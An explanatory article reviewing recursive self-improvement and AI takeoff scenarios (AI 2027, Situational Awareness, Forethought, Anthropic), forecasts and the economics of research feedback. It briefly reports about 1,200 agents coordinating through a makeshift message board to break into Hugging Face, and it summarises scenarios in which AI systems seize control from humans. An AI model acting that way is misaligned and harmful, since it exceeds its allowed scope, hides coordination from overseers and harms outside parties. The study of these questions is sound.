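# Recursive self-improvement takeoff scenarios and the evidence for and against them

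## What a recursive self-improvement scenario claims

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to developing the next ones. The idea dates from the 1960s and remained a thought experiment until the 2020s, when AI companies began using the models they were building to do parts of their own research. Some writers expect AI to take over the work of improving AI, progress to speed up sharply, and whoever controls the process to gain a lead that nobody can close. *AI 2027* is probably the best-known scenario of this kind.

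Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, whether that takes a week or twenty years. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which each gain in AI ability speeds up the next, so that progress accelerates by itself. Neither has to happen, because AI could help with AI research for decades and make it only somewhat faster.

### How companies build a frontier model

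A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is built around a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a change to the network's design or a different mix of training text. Researchers test these ideas on small models, because full-sized tests cost too much, and then use the successful ones in a large training run.

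The first stage of that run is pretraining. The network learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents, and its weights change slightly after each batch of predictions. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the patterns behind the successful ones more likely. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) attributes much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Engineers also wrap the model in a harness, the software that lets it run programs, open files and keep notes.

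Improving AI systems takes compute, meaning time on specialised chips. A company has to split its chips between serving customers, large training runs, and testing researchers' ideas (experiment compute). A team with twice as many ideas but no more chips can't test twice as many at the same scale.

AI can help at nearly every step of AI development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) adds that an AI system could make pretraining cheaper, fine-tune its own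 weights, rewrite its own harness, or design better chips. These routes differ a lot in speed. A new harness might be ready in a day, while a new chip has to be manufactured before it improves anything.

### Good's argument of 1965

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

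People who quote that last line often omit its condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge's *Technological Singularity* includes it. Vinge also quotes Good's forecast that someone would more likely than not build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which is stronger evidence against Good's timing than against his reasoning.

The reasoning has a gap. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated it as a series of premises. There will be AI as intelligent as an average human, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The last step needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This could be false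 because intelligence might have a ceiling, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or the returns might shrink. Chalmers imagines a 10% gain in intelligence that yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, as Good described, but there is no explosion because the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

Good also started with a machine that already surpassed everyone, so he did not need to consider the stage when people still do part of the work. AI research was at that stage in 2026.

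### What people mean by the term

Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains explode, merely multiply the speed of progress, or fizzle out. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet".

News coverage can blur the difference between AI that speeds up AI research and AI that fully trains its successor. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term "recursive self-improvement" to early signs, reported by Anthropic, that AI was "contributing to speeding up" AI research. The same article included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's prediction that there is a 60% or greater chance an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. A quick reader could easily conclude that AI models had already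 begun to do so. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also raised concerns in December 2025, describing recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

Others find the term inflated. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, who saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's account alongside a lot of sincere belief. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025. Its report describes some observers who expect fully automated AI research and others who regard all this as "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

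Ord's broad sense of the term is more useful. Recursive self-improvement in that sense is clearly happening already, so people can debate how far it will go. The stronger condition is called full automation of AI research, which means that AI could replace every human researcher at an AI company without loss of output.

### Five claims

A scenario that ends with one group in control depends on five claims, each building on the one before:

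1. AI does a growing share of AI research.
2. Overall AI progress speeds up because of it.
3. The acceleration sustains itself, with each gain helping to produce the next.
4. The resulting gain is large before limits bite.
5. A small group keeps that gain for long enough to turn it into decisive advantage.

A decisive advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom originally called a "decisive strategic advantage", is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals combined. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes the definition as advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". The paper also proposes a more precise test, which is that the holder has an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. By either standard, a company with the best model and the largest profits in the world falls well short if a few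 governments acting together could still shut it down.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next, because each can be true while its successor is false.

If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI cuts that half to nothing, the project finishes only twice as fast. Anthropic has met a version of this problem, because Claude produces so much code that human review has become a new bottleneck.

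A speed-up also doesn't have to continue. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975 in a pattern that looked exponential or even faster. A famous 1960 model extrapolated this growth to an infinite population in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

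Even a self-reinforcing acceleration will eventually stop. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to reach infinity, whatever the equations predict. The fourth claim depends on whether the acceleration stops after a modest improvement or after one of many orders of magnitude.

On the last claim, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that when capabilities escalate rapidly, a smaller lead in calendar time can give a larger absolute advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner for the view that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that rivals may catch up by stealing the leader's model weights, since the major companies are unlikely to be able to stop the best-resourced state hackers soon.

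Public statements about recursive self-improvement tend to concern the claims at the top of the list. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, find three claims in the letter: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and having the option to pace it is a good response. All three claims could be true even if no one ever gains a decisive advantage.

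### Multiplying the claims

We can see how the claims combine by giving each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones have come true. The figures below are only illustrative.

| Claim | Probability, given the claims above it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI does a growing share of AI research | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2. Overall progress speeds up | 0.7 | 63% |
| 3. The acceleration sustains itself | 0.5 | 32% |
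| 4. The gain is large | 0.5 | 16% |
| 5. A small group gains decisive advantage | 0.4 | 6% |

None of these estimates is dismissive, yet multiplied together they give about 6.3%. If new data settled the first claim and left the other estimates unchanged, the total would rise to 7%. Settling the second claim too would raise it to 10%. Most of the uncertainty is in the later claims, which is also where people disagree. Two people can nearly agree on how much AI research AI will do and still reach very different totals. Estimates of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 give 33%, while estimates of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 give about 0.5%.

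Some people distrust this kind of calculation, partly because of a failed forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump about 75%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", named the error the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy" and advised against this style of reasoning altogether.

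One mistake is to treat the stages as independent. A candidate who has survived four of them is evidently stronger than the forecaster thought. Likewise, if the first three claims have come true, research ideas have not run out and a chip shortage has not stopped progress, so the fourth claim is more probable than it looks today. As worded, the third claim can be true only if the first two are, so its probability on its own is already the running total of 32%. Multiplying the five running totals as if they described independent events gives about 0.2%, which is some 35 times too low.

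Splitting a scenario into too many steps similarly distorts the estimate. People avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make any scenario look unlikely by listing enough steps. Even at 80% per step, fifteen steps give a combined probability of 3.5%, and thirty give about 0.1%.

A chain also leaves out other routes. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later write-up of Yudkowsky's critique, points out that Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place. Similarly, a one-off speed-up that never sustains itself might still give someone a dangerous lead. The 6% is the probability of one path to decisive advantage, not the probability that AI goes badly. Carlsmith stresses that many competing AI systems could leave humans without power even if no single one dominated.

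None of this makes multiplying probabilities wrong. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates Yudkowsky had cited as an egregious example, replied that his probabilities were already conditional. A commenter on the exchange recalled that the best forecasters in a large prediction tournament routinely broke questions into stages. Using five steps, each conditional on the last, seems a reasonable compromise.

### Weighing evidence with the likelihood ratio

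The probabilities in such a chain should change as evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, measures how much they should change.

Suppose someone wakes up to a wet street and a grey sky and wonders whether it rained overnight. The street would be wet with 95% probability after rain and 5% without it (a street-cleaning lorry might have passed), a ratio of 19. In that town, the sky is grey on 90% of mornings after rain and 60% of other mornings, a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the starting odds by a ratio gives the new odds. If the odds of rain were 1 to 4, or 20%, the wet street alone would raise them to 19 to 4, or 83%, and the grey sky alone would raise them to 1.5 to 4, or 27%.

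Much of the news about recursive self-improvement is weak evidence for the third claim, that a self-sustaining acceleration is coming. For example, a report that AI writes most of a company's code is almost certain to appear whether that claim is true or AI is merely becoming a very good programming tool. The report is strong evidence for the first claim, but its likelihood ratio for the third is close to 1. A run of new models, each arriving faster than the last without more chips, would be stronger evidence for the third claim, because that claim predicts it and the rival explanations mostly don't.

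Likelihood ratios from different observations can be multiplied only if the observations are independent. A company's count of the code AI writes and its employees' sense of working faster both reflect the same tools in the same offices, so treating them as independent evidence counts nearly the same evidence twice.

The starting probability also matters. Thorstad argues that growth as fast and prolonged as an intelligence explosion requires is so unusual that the hypothesis deserves a low initial probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence. For someone who starts at 1%, evidence as strong as the wet street raises the probability only to 16%. No evidence can change the mind of someone who starts at exactly zero. Good, who worked on Bayesian statistics, which is built on this kind of updating, assigned a small positive probability even to the existence of God in case evidence turned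 up, according to an account of his life on Gizmodo.

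## How published scenarios are specified

An observation can favour one scenario over another only if the two predict different things. Writers on takeoff differ a lot in how much they predict. Some give a month for each milestone, while others only sort possible futures by speed.

### The older definitions

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Governments could pass laws and negotiate treaties during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one people could only use what they had prepared beforehand. A fast takeoff would also probably leave one project with a decisive advantage, since a rival a few months behind would barely have started when the leader finished.

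Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the amount of skilled effort going into improving it, and *R* is how hard it is to improve further, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance. While people do the work, *O* changes slowly. Once the system does most of the work itself, *O* grows with *I*. If *R* then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the increases in *O* and *R* cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. If *R* falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. Bostrom thought a takeoff, if it happened, would probably be explosive.

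Yudkowsky had argued for an even more abrupt version in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He thought a single AI that could rewrite its own code might go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or hours. Evolution had produced better minds and human culture better tools, but neither could redesign the process that produced them. An AI that could do this should either stall or improve explosively, he argued, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He liked to compare this to the first nuclear reactor. When each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, the reaction doubled about every two minutes. Had the average been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died out.

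An early version of the takeoff scenario involved a small team with a clever idea and modest hardware. AI has instead improved over many years in enormous data centres, which counts against that part of the scenario. This history is much weaker evidence about what will happen once AI can do all the research.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This test doesn't require a definition of human-level intelligence. World output now grows at about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic growth in history. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought AI systems somewhat worse than superintelligence would already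 be transforming the economy. Anyone with national accounts data can apply the test, but only after the fact, when the answer would be of little use.

### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The series starts from the growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by efficiency gains. Training compute for the best models was growing about threefold a year and better algorithms were adding roughly another threefold, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. Aschenbrenner extrapolated this growth and called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the job of an AI researcher by 2027.

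The company could then run many copies of the model. Aschenbrenner estimated that the available chips would support the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers, who might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. They would outnumber the staff of any AI company by more than 10,000 to one, but progress would be only about ten times faster because Aschenbrenner allowed for obstacles, above all the shortage of compute for experiments.

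The estimate of the workforce has held up fairly well. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) made a similar calculation with newer figures. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and an AI agent uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as current models.

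In the last part of *Situational Awareness*, the US government takes over AI development in 2027 or 2028 because officials realise that superintelligence would decide military competition. This part depends on political choices, which the trend lines do not measure.

### *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains its models to be good at AI research and uses each one to build the next. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the year.

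The scenario measures speed with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The figure includes time spent waiting for experiments, so it's a claim about research results and not about how fast anyone writes code. A supplement to the scenario gives a multiplier for each milestone:

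| Milestone | Definition | Multiplier | Time for one year of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply | 5 | 10 weeks |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all AI research tasks | 25 | 2 weeks |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better at AI research than the best human | 250 | 35 hours |
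| Artificial superintelligence | Is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | 4 hours |

The multipliers compare AI researchers with human researchers who face the same remaining problems, so the last row is not a forecast of 2,000 years of progress every year. If humans would run out of possible improvements after five to ten years, researchers working 100 times as fast would run out after 18 to 37 days.

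The compute available for experiments also limits how fast algorithms improve. In the scenario's September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Algorithmic progress becomes only about 50 times faster, because the copies spend so much time waiting for experiment results.

*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against a Chinese rival that has stolen an earlier model, and OpenBrain's AI systems gain control and kill humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and makes its AI safe, which leaves a small committee of executives and officials in charge of the world's most powerful technology.

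Kokotajlo's team called the 2027 sequence roughly its median guess and thought it could plausibly run about five times faster or slower. The step from superhuman coder to superintelligence, which takes nine months in the scenario, could therefore take anywhere from under two months to almost four years.

### Forethought's three feedback loops

Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes scenarios by what AI improves. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips, along with the factories and power stations these need.

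The loops differ mainly in their delays, which are shortest for software and longest for new factories because factories take years to build. Forethought therefore expects the software loop to start first. A software intelligence explosion needs only that loop. The chip-technology version adds better chip designs, and the full-production version also adds more factories.

The type of explosion would probably also affect who holds power. A single company could carry out a software intelligence explosion in secret, using chips it already had. A full-production explosion would need huge numbers of mines and factories and a huge amount of electricity, so outsiders would notice it, and countries with strong manufacturing would hold a large share of the power. A full-production explosion could also go further, because it keeps adding hardware after software improvements run out.

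The software version starts when AI can do all the research. According to *Import AI 406* (Clark, 2025), Forethought expects modern AI research to produce systems capable of building their successors. In August 2025, Forethought researchers gave about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are conditional on full automation and don't cover when it will happen.

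Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's Jack Clark and several academics, similarly define an intelligence explosion as years of advances compressed into months or less. In their illustrative calculation, which relies on uncertain estimates of the returns to research effort, progress becomes ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation. They say that defining an intelligence explosion precisely enough to detect one "remains an area for future work", but they list what governments should watch, including the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of improvement in algorithmic efficiency.

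### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic's June 2026 essay describes three possible futures and gives no dates or probabilities. In one, the trend stalls, perhaps because more compute and data can't produce good research judgement or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic includes this future "for completeness" and considers it unlikely, since no capability it measures has yet stopped following the same curve.

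The company thinks compounding efficiency gains are more likely. In this scenario, AI does most of the development work, while people choose the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Progress speeds up but stays under human control, because human judgement and review remain bottlenecks.

In the remaining scenario, AI systems design and build their own successors. The pace then depends on the supply of compute and how quickly the systems find efficiencies. Anthropic says this is the scenario in which it is least certain about alignment (whether the systems' goals match what their developers intend). Small flaws could compound as each model builds the next, until people lose control. Much of ordinary life would still change slowly, because some evidence, such as the effects of taking a drug for decades, takes decades to collect.

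The last two futures differ in whether people still set the research direction, and a company could move from one to the other gradually. If a chief scientist approves 99% of what an AI proposes, the scientist is formally in charge, but it's unclear which future the company is in.

### Self-improvement that fades

Many people who use AI for research every day think that it helps a great deal but will not lead to an explosion. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes this case in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026). Lambert says an explosion requires a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, each round brings larger gains than the last, and no efficiency is lost along the way. Lambert expects friction to break these conditions and progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. In Bostrom's equation, that means difficulty rises about as fast as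 ability.

Part of the friction is that AI systems are best at improving one number at a time. Agents can already lower a small model's test loss (its error at predicting text it hasn't seen). But a lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful to people, and a leading model has to be good at hundreds of things at once. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance without damaging something else. Lambert had seen a similar promise fail with AutoML, a field that automated the search for better network designs. It attracted immense hype between 2017 and 2022 but never changed Lambert's job.

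It is also hard to get value from many agents at once. A researcher can gain a lot from managing three or four, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone can for 300. Copies of the same model also tend to produce the same ideas. Lambert expects AI managers to run into this problem too. Finally, people control the budget, and no company is likely to hand billions of dollars of compute to AI systems without arguing about it first.

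These are good reasons to doubt the most extreme speeds but weaker reasons to expect no acceleration, because Lambert's third condition is stricter than necessary. A loop can waste half of every improvement and still accelerate if the other half is enough to make the next round faster. Whether it accelerates depends on the size of the losses, which the essay doesn't estimate.

There is also evidence against the claim about coordination. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, set up a makeshift message board and used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This suggests that large groups of agents can organise themselves better than a person trying to invent 300 tasks would guess, but it doesn't refute Lambert, because hacking has a clearer goal than research.

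### The scenarios side by side

| Scenario | What starts the loop | Speed | What slows or stops it | Who holds the result | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | AI that can do an AI researcher's job, around 2027 | A decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less | Experiment compute, harder ideas | A US government project | No such AI by 2028, or such AI and little speed-up |
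| *AI 2027* | A superhuman coder in March 2027 | Superintelligence about nine months later | Experiment compute, then physical limits | A small committee, or the AI | Milestones that slip by years or bring small multipliers |
| Forethought, software only | Full automation of AI research | Probably over three years of progress in under one | Diminishing returns | One company or a few | Full automation without acceleration |
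| Forethought, full production | AI and robots that make chips and factories | Slower to start, able to go further | Materials, energy, construction time | Countries with strong industry | Automated factories that don't multiply output |
| Anthropic, compounding gains | Already under way | No figure | Human judgement and review | Organisations that use AI well | Capability curves that flatten |
| Anthropic, full self-improvement | AI that builds its successor | Set by compute | Supply of compute | Unclear, possibly the AI | Research judgement that stops improving |
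| Interconnects | Already under way | Roughly linear | Narrow automation, coordination, budgets | Two or three companies | Progress that keeps accelerating without more people or chips |

Only *AI 2027* and, to a lesser extent, *Situational Awareness* make dated predictions that a reader can check. Forethought's claims are precise but conditional on full automation, so nobody can test them directly until that happens. Lambert's claim is testable now in principle, but it takes years to distinguish linear progress from the early part of an accelerating curve. Anthropic's three futures cover nearly every possible outcome, so almost no observation could rule out all three.

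A scenario that gives a month for every event is precise but not necessarily plausible, and it is almost certain to be wrong in its details. A vague scenario can turn out right just because many outcomes would fit it. Including dates lets readers measure how early or late a forecast was.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) was the first formal comparison of the scenario with events. It found in February 2026 that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the takeoff depicted for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic would put the takeoff between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. They also expected slower growth in compute and staff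 to cause further delay, not counting any help from AI.

The aggregate mixes benchmark scores with data-centre construction, revenue and company valuations. The measure closest to recursive self-improvement, how much AI speeds up AI software research, scored only 17%. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that the score was low mostly because the team had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The speed-up grew at roughly the predicted rate from a lower starting point, and by the end of 2025 it had reached about the level originally assumed for April. This was the most important number in the scenario, and the team got its value wrong at the time of writing, which shows how hard it is to measure.

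Their own forecasts moved away from the scenario and then partway back. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029, more than two and a half years after the scenario's superhuman coder. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, after new models did better than expected on long coding tasks. The two milestones differ slightly. An automated coder exists once a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software, which could happen while the best engineers still beat the AI at some tasks.

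In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed the dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* but criticised their main method. They had been extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but it was unclear what length, if any, would amount to full automation of coding. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down a lot. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given that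 milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The July figure of 25% behind schedule averages many measures, while the November figure of five months ahead depends on one estimate for one company, so together they do not establish that the world moved from behind schedule to ahead of it. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The group also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors.

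All these comparisons concern the easier part of the forecast. Kokotajlo's team wrote in 2025 that their predictions through 2026 were much better grounded than the later ones, because the earlier predictions mostly extended existing trends. The superhuman coder isn't due until March 2027. Second Thoughts argues that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something messier make similar predictions for the period before very capable AI arrives. Lifland replied that useful evidence would appear earlier, but that interpreting it would take care. The two views are compatible. A good record up to December 2026 is some evidence that the team understands AI trends, but only weak evidence that the multipliers of 25 or 250 will follow.

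### Stated probabilities

In *Import AI 455* (4 May 2026), Jack Clark (2026) gave one of the most widely quoted estimates: a 60% or higher chance that, by the end of 2028, AI research will be done with no human involvement, by a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". This condition is easier to meet than the one Axios reported, in which a model actually trains its successor. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also reports a 30% estimate for 2027. By October, in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) thought it "evident we're in the early stages of the singularity", a claim with no checkable threshold.

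In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 16 November 2026 (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If it arrived in that time and world output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his 2018 test, because output has grown by less than a fifth over the past four years. Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

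Patel (2026) hosted Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil put the chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil used the term to mean that AI systems improve themselves by many orders of magnitude with a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Patel's summary describes a slightly different event, AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and gives Erdil's figure as about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

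The disagreement is largely about whether the loop can sustain itself without more chips. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He then expects a large acceleration that quickly removes remaining weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data models need to learn. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is too limited to justify high confidence. Both agreed that the gap between their figures wasn't enormous, and that a plan is needed whichever is right.

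Erdil's view has also changed. In April 2025, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected transformative AI in 2045 or later, and Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) lists them as thinking an intelligence explosion implausible. Going from there to 10–20% within three years is a considerable shift, though Erdil remains more sceptical than the others.

These people are not a random sample of the field, since they became prominent partly by having strong views on this subject. Clark also works for a company whose products benefit from the belief that AI is about to become very powerful.

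### What AI researchers say in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven of the 25 through a literature search, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were academics.

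Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But sixteen interviews included doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons, most often a shortage of compute. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

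Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they were confident because they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics described a culture in which talking about an intelligence explosion could make someone look like a crackpot. Both groups also have incentives, since companies need to attract investors and academics need to satisfy sceptical reviewers. The split could mean that insiders know more, but it is equally consistent with believers choosing to work at AI companies.

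Twenty participants gave clear answers about who would have access to models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep the models for internal use, and the reason they gave most often was competitive advantage. A fifth expected public release, citing the need for revenue. The rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

The study's results can't be generalised to most AI researchers, because only 14% of those invited took part and recruitment favoured people who had already written or thought about the subject. One author did the thematic coding alone, and the team used Claude to classify participants' positions. The interviews took place before most of the progress of 2026. Field and colleagues present the results as a description of participants' reasons and don't claim a consensus.

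The most useful answers are probably those about what would change participants' minds. Participants in eight interviews mentioned coding ability, including how long an AI system can work alone. Those in five mentioned demonstrations such as a newly discovered algorithm or a model trained without human help. One participant wanted to see AI make researchers ten times as productive. Another suggested watching for AI that can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, which then seemed about five doublings away. According to Anthropic, METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours by spring 2026, more than three of those five doublings.

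## Whether improvements make further improvements easier or harder

Even an AI system that can finish 40-hour research tasks won't necessarily keep progress accelerating, because the research gets harder. Every software improvement lets a company run more or better AI researchers, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this with a toy example. A company's fixed stock of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half.

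If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the work needed grows by less than a factor of two from one doubling to the next.

### The feedback equation

The standard model of this process comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy. For AI software it becomes:

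$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

*A* is software efficiency, or how much an AI company can do with a given amount of computing power. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if it is 0.6, they are only about 1.5 times as fast.

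The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

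$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as *A* rises. Steady growth then requires more and more researchers, as happened in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development.

Full automation of AI research changes what *L* depends on. The number of AI researchers a company can run is its compute, *C*, multiplied by how efficiently its software uses that compute, so *L* = *CA*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

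$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate is now proportional to *A* to the power λ − β. With a fixed stock of chips, growth speeds up exactly when λ > β, or equivalently when the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, exceed 1. When effort grows steadily, *r* equals the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the toy example, *r* is about 0.6 in the version that slows down and about 1.7 in the version that accelerates.

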